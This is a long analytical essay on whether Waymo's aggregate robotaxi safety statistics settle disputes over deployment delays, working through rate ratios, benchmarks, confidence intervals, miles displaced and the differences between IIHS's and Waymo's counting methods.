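# When one favorable safety number should settle a dispute about deploying AI

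## The claim that delay costs lives

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its record dominates the debate over how fast to let driverless cars spread because, unlike its competitors, it voluntarily publishes how far its cars drive. By Waymo's count, they covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

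A figure of this kind is an aggregate safety number: a single rate or percentage that sums up harm over all the people, places and situations in the data. Many people who want faster deployment take a further step from it. If the cars are this much safer, they argue, then permits, hearings and bans cost lives for as long as they last. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. The status quo kills people.
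2. The system does less harm than the status quo per unit of use, for example per mile.
3. Deployment replaces the status quo, so that the system's miles take the place of human miles.
4. Therefore each day of delay kills the difference.

Premise 1 is secure, and it does not depend on Waymo's data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024 and estimates 36,640 for 2025, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*.

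The number strongly supports premise 2 for injuries on the city streets where Waymo drives. For deaths the support is indirect, because Waymo itself says it has too few miles to test them separately. The step from "harms less" to "kills less" is therefore a plausible inference.

The number is not evidence for or against premise 3. A robotaxi ride might replace a drunk drive home, a sober Uber ride, a bus trip or no trip at all. The number of lives saved depends on which of these it replaces, but Waymo's crash rate per mile would be the same in all four cases. Lives saved also depend on the size of the fleet. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* compares fewer than 4,000 robotaxis nationwide with 285 million registered vehicles. The conclusion also relies on an unlisted assumption that the harm rate will stay the same as the fleet grows, the software changes and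 the cars reach new places.

### How to read the number

Premise 2 compares two rates, and an independent study has counts small enough to follow by hand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 64 such crashes to Waymo's driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

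Those miles are the exposure, the amount of use over which one counts harms. Dividing crashes by exposure gives the rate, or 64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles. The count of 64 is nearly useless without the miles, because a fleet that drives twice as far will have about twice as many crashes even if it drives just as well.

The benchmark is the rate used for comparison, here that of human drivers in the same four cities, which the study's result implies was about 4 crashes per million miles. Dividing the system's rate by the benchmark gives the rate ratio, 1.28 / 4 = 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes. A different benchmark can give a very different answer. Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's existing for-hire cars and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) calls that finding wrong.

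The number of crashes also depends partly on luck. Another 50 million miles of identical driving might have brought 55 crashes, or 75. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. For a count of 64, the standard limits are about 49 and 82, which puts the rate ratio between 0.25 and 0.41, far below 1 even at the unfavorable end. The human rate is based on 222 billion miles, so chance hardly affects it.

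The same exercise shows how precise the 95% headline is. Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. The confidence limits on a count of 3 are roughly 0.6 and 8.8, so the data fit a true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. That range strongly supports the claim that there were far fewer serious crashes, but gives little support for a figure as precise as 95%. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for errors in counting crashes or choosing the benchmark.

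### The people who make the argument

R Street, a free-market think tank, made this argument in 2018, when Waymo had only recently begun driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix. *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* responded to a proposal to keep the cars on private tracks until they had proved safer than human drivers. It argued that such proof could take decades and that, with nearly 40,000 Americans dying on the roads each year, a delay that long could "conservatively-speaking, cost tens of thousands of lives." Nobody had a meaningful driverless crash rate at the time, so Premise 2 was still an expectation.

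Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who treats crash victims, supplied the evidence in a New York Times op-ed of December 2, 2025. CleanTechnica's *Car Crashes Are A Public Health Crisis. Autonomous Cars Are The Cure* recounts that Slotkin used data from nearly 100 million driverless miles, which showed 91% fewer serious crashes. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the op-ed's most widely circulated passage, which compares the case to ending a medical trial early because the treatment plainly works, and continues: "There's a public health imperative to quickly expand the adoption of autonomous vehicles." The rest of the op-ed was more careful. Slotkin said this was not a call to replace every vehicle at once, acknowledged that the benefit shrinks if robotaxis mostly draw riders from trains and buses, and asked for independent auditors to check the companies' data.

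Slotkin (2026) returned to the subject that July in the magazine Noema with *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, citing 220 million miles and a 94% reduction. The essay opens with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stalled at dark intersections. The stalled cars made the news, though nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, mostly without coverage. Slotkin blames a double standard that "allows people to die by slowing the adoption of things that would save them." The essay projects a benefit comparable to that of seat belts "if the results hold as deployment scales." Whether they will hold is a large part of the dispute.

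In The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, the journalist Kelsey Piper calls self-driving cars "a pretty good cure for car accidents" and calculates that an 80% cut in US road deaths would save more than 31,000 lives a year. The arithmetic is right, but it applies Waymo's ratio to every road death in the country, which assumes premise 3 in its strongest form. Piper also says that people who like driving can keep doing it. Permission to operate would therefore save some fraction of the 31,000, and that saving would build up gradually as people adopt the cars. Piper does not extend the argument to all AI and opposes letting companies build superintelligence.

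John Stossel makes the claim without conditions. His Reason article *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) concludes that, with 100 Americans dying in cars every day, politicians who slow down self-driving cars have "blood on their hands."

### The people who dispute it

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, wrote the best-known reply, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, for Bloomberg CityLab in January 2026. The article first disputes premise 2. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that no unbiased, transparent analysis existed. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed to two fatal crashes in 127 million Waymo miles, a higher rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

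Piper answered within weeks in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, disclosing that her wife works at Google. Her main correction is that the human and Waymo figures use different units. The human figure divides all vehicles' miles by deaths, while the Waymo figure counts each time one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash. A two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death by the first method and two involvements by the second. Counting involvements for both, Piper gets one per 56 million miles for human drivers and one per about 64 million for Waymo. She then says, correctly, that two fatal crashes are almost no evidence either way, and bases her case on injuries and airbag deployments.

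Piper's argument is stronger here. Zipper goes from saying that we cannot yet compare deaths to saying that we cannot yet compare crashes, but ample crash data already existed. The IIHS study, published six months later, addressed much of Liu's complaint, although it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. The IIHS president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." Nobody in the dispute, including Waymo, claims that the fatality record is conclusive by itself.

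Zipper has a stronger case against premise 3. Cheap, pleasant robotaxis may increase the total amount of driving, and if the cars are 20% safer but total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo's record is far better than that example. At a rate ratio of 0.18 for injury crashes, replacing one human-driven mile prevents as many injury crashes as about four and a half additional robotaxi miles would cause. Extra driving would therefore probably shrink Waymo's benefit without erasing it, but it could easily erase the benefit of a mediocre competitor. Riders who switch from trains and buses, which are already very safe, would reduce the benefit further.

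Governments also have other ways to reduce road deaths. Zipper told a New York conference in April 2026 that the city had just had 205 road deaths, its fewest since 1910, without any robotaxis (Streetsblog NYC, *A Solution, But To What Problem?*, 2026). He added that companies that cared only about safety would start in rural areas. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made a similar point in testimony to the US Senate, saying that driving in the US is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia and that neither country owes its better record to driverless cars (Stanford CIS, 2026).

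Bailey and Erickson made this objection years earlier in *Selling AI* (2019). They describe a "rhetoric of safety" that presents the driverless car as the only solution to road deaths and so crowds out seat belt laws, roundabouts and lower speeds. One of their examples is the figure of 1.25 million road deaths a year worldwide. In 2018, Waymo's chief executive predicted that driverless cars would reduce deaths by that many a year, which assumes they would work equally well on every road on earth. Bailey and Erickson do not dispute that the cars could be safe.

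Piper replies that allowing Waymo costs taxpayers nothing, so a city can have roundabouts as well. That seems right, because blocking robotaxis can do harm even if other remedies exist. But those other remedies are a reason not to treat robotaxis as the only one, and Zipper worries that officials will put off unpopular street redesigns while they wait for the technology.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied the safety of these vehicles, has a more basic disagreement. In online comments, he calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to take years to learn the net effect at scale, but even a good net figure would not satisfy him. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safe enough" has to mean far more than "safer than a human driver". A system could halve passenger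 deaths and kill more pedestrians while still lowering the total, which they call risk transfer. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman adds that a net figure also misses negligent driving and equity. Waymo's data show no sign of risk transfer to pedestrians as a group, since its injury crashes with them are 93% below the benchmark. But the general point still holds, because the net figure alone could not have shown this.

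### What it would take to settle the dispute

A number settles a dispute about deployment when no further finding one could reasonably expect would change the decision. A number can be very good evidence and still not meet this standard, which depends on the decision as much as on the number.

Suppose Phoenix is deciding whether to let Waymo keep driving on the streets it already uses. If an audit found that the human benchmark was twice as high as it should be, the overall rate ratio for injury crashes would rise from 0.18 to 0.36. If the audit also found that Waymo had missed half its own injury crashes, the ratio would reach about 0.71, still in the cars' favor. Errors that large would be a scandal, but on injuries alone they would not change the answer. A state deciding whether to admit every company's driverless cars to every road, including freeways and snowy roads, could also treat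 Waymo's figures as some evidence. But it is easy to name findings that would change the state's answer, and one should expect to see some of them.

Piper and Zipper are partly arguing about different things for this reason. Piper insists that a city official decides about Waymo in particular, while Zipper's headline is about robotaxis. Waymo judges whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not claim that its comparison with human drivers shows the cars are safe enough.

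Even so, waiting is not the safe default when a number does not settle the dispute. The official still has to decide, and delay can lead to deaths even when nobody can say how many.

The gaps in the argument suggest an order in which to check it. The first step is to identify the delay in dispute and estimate how many deaths it would cause, which may be far fewer than the national death toll. The next is to check what the company counted, whom it used for comparison, and whether the advantage holds within individual cities or types of road. An average can also hide worse results for some people and situations, and it can miss disasters too rare to have happened yet. After these checks, how much proof to demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Medicine has long experience of acting on early favorable results. Language models are a harder case because conversations are much less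 uniform units than miles. Officials can also choose an option between a ban and full release by expanding deployment in stages as the evidence comes in.

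## Working out what the disputed delay would cost

If Americans go on dying on the roads at the 2024 rate, about 19,600 of them will die during any six-month hold on a robotaxi service. Nearly all of them would die without the hold too, because the service would have carried a tiny share of the traffic. National tolls come up in this debate anyway. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, cited 35,200 road deaths in a year and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?", as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) recounts. To answer that question one needs a product of two other numbers:

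cost of delay = harm avoided per mile × miles that the delay prevents

The harm from a delay depends on how many crashes the service avoids per mile and how many miles of its driving are lost. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 0.20 per million miles, and 841 fewer injury crashes, or 3.1 per million. Suppose a city delays a service for six months, and the service would have driven 10 million miles a year. It would drive 5 million fewer miles, so at Waymo's rates the delay would lead to about one additional serious crash and 15 or 16 additional injury crashes.

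We can only estimate a rough upper limit for deaths. By Piper's count, human drivers nationally are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about 0.09 fatal crashes over 5 million miles, which is the most that even flawless robotaxis could avoid. It would therefore take about eleven such delays to add one involvement in a fatal crash.

The same method roughly reproduces the company's own estimate for its whole fleet. Waymo (2026) calculated in March that its cars, driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that pace they drive 4.6 million miles in eight days, which at 0.20 crashes prevented per million miles gives 0.9 crashes. By Waymo's estimate, shutting down the entire fleet at its March size for a year would have led to at most about 46 more serious-injury crashes, most of which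 would have killed nobody. Preventing those crashes is a real benefit, but a tiny one beside a national toll of 39,000 deaths.

### Getting the rate and the miles right

The uncertainty in the 95% figure hardly changes the estimated harm from the delay. If the low count of serious crashes is due to luck and the true reduction is only 85%, the number of serious crashes avoided per million miles falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The local human crash rate matters much more. Waymo puts the human benchmark at 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, against 0.02 and 0.01 for its own cars. The percentage reductions are similar, at 94% and 90%. But the six-month hold would lead to nearly two additional serious crashes in San Francisco and less than half of one in Phoenix, because the human crash rate is lower in Phoenix.

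The miles are harder to estimate because new services grow. If the company catches up after the hold to the fleet size it would have had anyway, the city loses only some of the early driving, when the service is small. If the hold pushes the whole growth path back by six months, the service stays half a year behind until it stops growing, and the city loses the equivalent of half a year of driving at full size. For a service that starts at 10 million miles a year and levels off at 100 million, this second case means 50 million lost miles and about ten serious crashes instead of one. People who say a short delay does little harm are usually assuming the first case, while people who call it deadly are assuming the second.

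Many of the current disputes are about something other than a fixed hold, and the miles at stake differ enormously:

- San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants stricter state rules for major events and emergencies, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Even a rule that took every car in a 10-million-mile service off the road for ten days a year would prevent only about 270,000 miles. At the average rate, that costs one serious crash every 18 years.
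- Two San Diego council members want a slower rollout, as reported in KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is closest to the six-month example, and the answer depends on how much slower.
- Minneapolis is considering a rule that would put paid human monitors in the cars, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*. The rule would act through price. One would have to estimate how many rides the extra wage would eliminate, and it might be all of them.
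- California has barred Waymo from freeways, which is part of the background to Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. Waymo's published comparison leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them, so the 0.20 figure cannot price this restriction.

### RAND's much larger estimate

The main model of how many lives would be lost by waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars for consumer use once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, the 10% policy saved at least as many lives as the others under every set of conditions they tried, and in some cases over half a million more.

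RAND's article on the study gives the number of scenarios as 500 and describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer arrive in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving 40 years after their introduction. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of driving in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

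Very little of that gap comes from the first, mediocre cars. If cars that are 10% safer do 5% of the driving, they prevent about 0.5% of deaths, or fewer than 200 a year at the 2016 toll. Most of the gap comes from the middle decades, when excellent cars do much of the nation's driving in one scenario and little or none in the other. A delay produces a gap this large only if it postpones the widespread use of excellent cars, which a hold in one city may not do.

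The model is also more a calculator than a forecast. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the growth of driving, the safety trend of ordinary cars, the speed of adoption, the effect on travel demand and the rate at which driverless cars improve. The last input matters most. RAND argued that driverless cars learn mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road also keeps them from improving. *The Enemy of Good* describes one situation in which waiting would do little harm, where the cars improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but calls it implausible.

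Something close to it has since happened. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. That exceeds RAND's 75% threshold, although only on selected city streets without snow. Waymo cites the RAND study to argue that society should not wait for perfect cars. But Waymo might now meet the kind of strict safety standard RAND warned about on those streets, so the study is less relevant to today's disputes over Waymo than its fame suggests. It applies more directly to a competitor whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers.

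In the study, waiting never saves more lives, even when the cars improve rapidly early on. One reason is that all three policies admit only cars that are already safer than people. The comparison leaves out the case in which regulators wrongly believe a car is 10% safer, and Kalra told RAND's writer that nobody yet had an accepted way to tell whether a car is that safe. The report was more moderate than its title. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives over* (2017) quotes a passage in which the report suggests that "a middle ground" of performance requirements may save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded the driverless vehicle company Nuro and previously worked on Google's cars, and said this had no influence on the report.

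### How much human driving a robotaxi replaces

So far the calculation has assumed that every robotaxi mile replaces one human-driven mile. Let *f* stand for the number of human-driven miles that each robotaxi mile actually replaces. With Waymo's figures of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars, the injury crashes avoided per million robotaxi miles are

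3.77 × *f* − 0.67

At *f* = 1 this gives the 3.1 used above. At *f* = 0.5 it gives 1.2, and the six-month hold results in about six extra injury crashes instead of fifteen. The benefit disappears at *f* = 0.18, when it takes about 5.6 robotaxi miles to replace one human mile. For the cars in Zipper's example, which are only 20% safer, it disappears at 1.25 robotaxi miles per human mile.

Empty driving alone could produce the lower figure. Robotaxis travel without passengers between rides and on the way to charging, and Waymo's mileage includes those trips. Suppose a third of the miles are empty and all the passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars. Then *f* is 0.67, and the benefit per mile is about 40% below the headline figure. If the passengers would otherwise have hailed an Uber, which also drives empty between rides, the correction is much smaller. Waymo describes its present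 service as comparable to human ride-hailing, which makes the smaller correction more likely for now.

Waymo responds to the concern about added travel by arguing that its cars prevent over 80% of crashes, so total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This arithmetic is wrong, and the error does not always favor Waymo. If robotaxis replaced all human driving, total mileage could grow by about 460% before injury crashes returned to their old level. But if they replaced only 1% of human driving, adding about 4.6% to total mileage would cancel their benefit. Waymo's conclusion still looks right at present, since nothing suggests that its cars drive anything like the break-even figure of 5.6 miles for each human mile they replace. Waymo also cites studies in which shared driverless fleets greatly reduce total driving, but those are forecasts about a different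 kind of service.

When riders switch from transit, the bus usually still runs without them, so *f* is zero for their trips. A million robotaxi miles of this kind add 0.67 injury crashes. The same is true of trips that people would otherwise have walked or skipped. Some of the skipped trips were impossible for elderly or blind people before, which is a good reason to want the cars but does not reduce crashes.

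The size of these shifts is mostly guesswork. The National Academies list several ways personally owned driverless cars could increase driving, such as letting people work or relax on the way, and call much of their discussion "necessarily speculative". Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), writing for an MIT task force on the future of work, raise the possibility that public transit will collapse after riders abandon it. If that happened, the remaining bus riders would have to travel some other way, and a calculation based on robotaxi trips alone would leave out the harm to them.

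Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, prefers to count deaths per head of population because that would reflect extra driving, which a rate per mile leaves out. This is the better measure of a transport system, but a few hundred robotaxis will not noticeably change it in a large city, so it cannot settle an early decision.

Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, argues that San Diego needs safer streets and better transit instead. This objection affects the calculation only if a hold on robotaxis makes those improvements more likely. Someone who claims that it does should be able to name the bus line or street redesign that the city would drop without the hold.

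### What else limits the fleet

Delaying a permit prevents miles only if the company has cars to send. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, and there are fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the country, so its cars average at least 1,000 miles a week each. A service of 10 million miles a year therefore needs at most about 200 cars. If the delay leaves those cars in a depot, all of their miles are lost. If the company is short of cars, it can use them in another city, and the effect of the delay is then the difference in crashes prevented between the two cities. Sending San Francisco's cars to Phoenix would result in about 1.4 additional serious crashes, compared with nearly two if the cars sat idle, while sending Phoenix's cars to San Francisco would reduce crashes overall.

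Money and demand limit growth as well. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) points to the extra cost of self-driving equipment, which a taxi company can spread over 20 or more hours of use a day but a private owner cannot. It also cites the journalist Timothy Lee's observation that a company whose cars constantly needed remote help might have to hire so many operators that it lost the savings from having no drivers. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, 68% of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars in 2023, up from 55%. Lifting a permit rule would not change any of this, so we can't attribute all the miles that robotaxis don't drive to the rule.

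### When haste causes the delay

Advocates of caution also argue that their approach could save lives, since a bad early launch can set back the whole technology. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", with potentially the greatest loss of life of all. This was her judgment, not a result of the model, whose listed inputs don't include any effect of crashes on adoption. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) responds similarly to the charge that research on the ethics of these cars kills people by delaying the cars. It argues that the public is more likely to trust the cars if they behave in ways the public finds acceptable.

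Some evidence suggests a lasting setback. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* concludes that the death slowed commercialization. Brookings adds that most carmakers then turned from selling self-driving cars to the public toward driverless ride services. But Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after its rival Cruise lost its California permit and shut down in 2023, and California extended Waymo's permission to highways in March 2024. The company at fault seems to have suffered most, though nobody knows how much faster the others would have grown without these failures.

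One can still work out how large the effect would have to be. If a bad launch stopped Waymo's whole fleet for two years, there would be about 90 more serious crashes at the March pace. A six-month hold in one city would lead to about one more. The hold would therefore prevent more serious crashes than it caused if it lowered the chance of such a halt by a little over one percentage point. That is a small reduction to expect from a hold during which engineers fix a known fault or officials learn something they need to know, but a hold in which nobody does anything different would not achieve it.

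### When the cost of delay dominates

The table applies Waymo's average rate of 0.20 to four decisions and assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one.

| Decision | Miles prevented | Serious crashes not avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days a year off the road for a service of 10 million miles a year | 0.27 million | 0.05 |
| Six-month hold on the same service | 5 million | 1 |
| One-year halt of Waymo's fleet at its March 2026 pace | 208 million | 42 |
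| Two-year hold on robotaxis that would do 1% of US driving | 64 billion | 13,000 |

The last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies the crash rates of a few cities to the whole country. Still, thousands of additional serious crashes should decide the matter unless opponents can point to a danger of similar size. If the delay would lead to only one serious crash, a person would still be badly hurt, but a modest improvement in emergency access or a repaired software fault could outweigh that harm.

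No company could drive 32 billion miles a year today, which is about 150 times Waymo's March pace. A ban now would do harm on that scale only by delaying the growth needed to reach that mileage. A national ban with no end date could well do so, and so could a patchwork of state bans that discouraged investors from paying for new cars. The advocates' argument is strong against such bans, even after generous deductions for empty miles and former bus riders. But if a city wants six months to fix a named problem, the argument is weak unless the advocates can show that the hold would slow the company's growth well beyond that city.

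## Checking what was counted and against whom

IIHS concluded that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than people, starting from 372 reported crashes on public roads between July 2021 and the end of 2024. Without any adjustment, though, the same reports give a crash rate 83% higher than the human one. The cars had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same cities had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles.

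The first comparison is wrong because it counts different things on each side. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars, including trivial contact until the rule changed in 2025. Crashes by human drivers enter police databases only if somebody reports them, and over half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported. A reader judging a rate ratio therefore needs to know what counted as harm on each side, how it was discovered, which miles went into the rate, whose driving set the benchmark and who did the counting.

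### How IIHS counted

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the 68% figure, began with 1,692 reports from all operators. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They excluded two more because the descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

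They then read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. A deployed airbag always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which made up 22% of the total. Waymo had 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation.

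The benchmark for human drivers comes from 900,509 crash involvements in police databases in Arizona, California and Texas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Over about 222 billion miles, the human rate was 4.06 crash involvements per million miles. The rate ratio of 0.32 is based on this benchmark and has a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

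The coding involved a lot of judgment. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 39 were coded "maybe", and without them the reduction would be 88%. The authors also rejected 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor, and counting any of those would shrink the reduction. For Waymo to match the human rate, people would have had to report about 139 of them, or nearly half.

The likely error is much smaller. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the federal reports with a written rubric. The model classified 26.8% of crashes in a sample like IIHS's as at least possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the rate ratio would be 0.39.

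Teoh and colleagues also checked how often the reports mentioned police involvement. The rate was 68% for "yes", 42% for "maybe" and 16% for "no", which they took as a sign that their method overcounted Waymo's crashes. That conclusion is doubtful because the three groups together have about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. About 92 of the 180 come from the "no" group, because it is so large. But using 180 would raise the rate ratio only to about 0.36.

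The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and that problem is harder to fix. Nearly all the descriptions contained redactions. Jang found that in 18% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, the model classified the crash as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. Companies can also make larger omissions. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

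### How Waymo counted

Waymo avoids most of this judgment by counting outcomes that appear in both kinds of data: any injury, a serious injury or death, and an airbag deployment. In its own crashes, Waymo counts any alleged injury. This definition is broader than IIHS's and gives Waymo 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.28 in the IIHS study, although the periods differ. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or in which someone hit the car while it was properly parked, because police data do not count such vehicles either. Neither method covers harm without a collision, such as a stalled car holding up an ambulance.

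Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Its 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, so two more would lower it to 91%.

The first of two adjustments to the human benchmark for injuries accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious crashes, so those reductions may be understated.

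The second adjustment is for location. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo staff, divide each county into cells of a little over one square kilometer. They calculate the human crash rate in each cell and weight it by how much Waymo drives there:

benchmark = sum of (Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) / Waymo's total miles

Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their overall rate is 3.2. If robotaxis drive 60% of their miles downtown, people driving the same mix would have a rate of 5.6. A robotaxi fleet with 3.2 crashes per million miles would look no better than people when compared with their overall rate, but 43% better when compared with people driving the same mix.

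The weighting raised the injury benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. The method is sound, though there is reason to be wary when a company adjusts a benchmark in its own favor. The same calculation lowered the benchmark, to Waymo's disadvantage, when its driverless cars drove mainly in San Francisco's quieter Sunset neighborhood. Waymo also publishes the miles and crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

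The headline figures do not adjust for time of day. Chen and colleagues found that Waymo did about 40% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., while human drivers did 24% of theirs in those hours. Matching the hours would have raised the San Francisco injury benchmark by about 5%. In July, Waymo (2026) described benchmarks matched by hour and day of the week, and reported that people's fatal crash rates rise sharply late at night and on weekends.

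The general method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes.

### Why San Francisco comes out differently

Waymo and IIHS agree that the cars crash less, but they disagree about where the advantage is greatest. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's data, at 90%. In the IIHS study, it has the smallest reduction in police-reportable crashes, at 35%, excluding Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

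One reason is that the two figures measure different outcomes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction in San Francisco. California's statewide database must include injury crashes, but some police agencies send it few or none of the crashes that only damaged property. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix. That difference is consistent with missing minor crashes in California, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports would also contribute. Federal rules required Waymo to report its minor crashes, so leaving out minor human crashes makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

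The other reason is that IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within the city. For 2022, IIHS reports 2.55 police-reported human crashes per million miles in the wider area, while Chen and colleagues report 5.86 for San Francisco County, 2.3 times as many. The table starts from IIHS's injury benchmark and adds Waymo's choices one at a time, comparing each result with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

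| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, whole urbanized area | 1.27 | 47% |
| County only (× 2.3) | 2.9 | 77% |
| Weighted by where Waymo drives (× 1.38) | 4.0 | 83% |
| Corrected for unreported crashes (÷ 0.68) | 5.9 | 89% |
| Waymo's published benchmark | 6.71 | 90% |

These steps are approximate because the factor of 2.3 comes from crashes of all severities and the two studies estimate human mileage differently. Still, the steps account for most of the difference, and the choice of area matters most. IIHS defends the wider area as reasonable and easier to define, but Waymo's choice is better here because a robotaxi ride in San Francisco mostly replaces driving there. The 35% figure is therefore probably too low. Even the least favorable combination, Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes with IIHS's low benchmark,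 leaves a reduction of 47%.

### Vehicles, events and empty cars

Piper corrected the fatality figures by counting vehicles in crashes on both sides of the comparison, and this matters for ordinary crashes too. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, according to Waymo. If IIHS had counted each human crash only once, the human rate would have fallen to about 2.3, and Waymo's reduction would have shrunk from 68% to 43%.

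Empty cars distort the comparison in Waymo's favor. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody in them. At least 25 of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with people aboard. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as the crashes of occupied cars did, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes, and its reduction in the IIHS data would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

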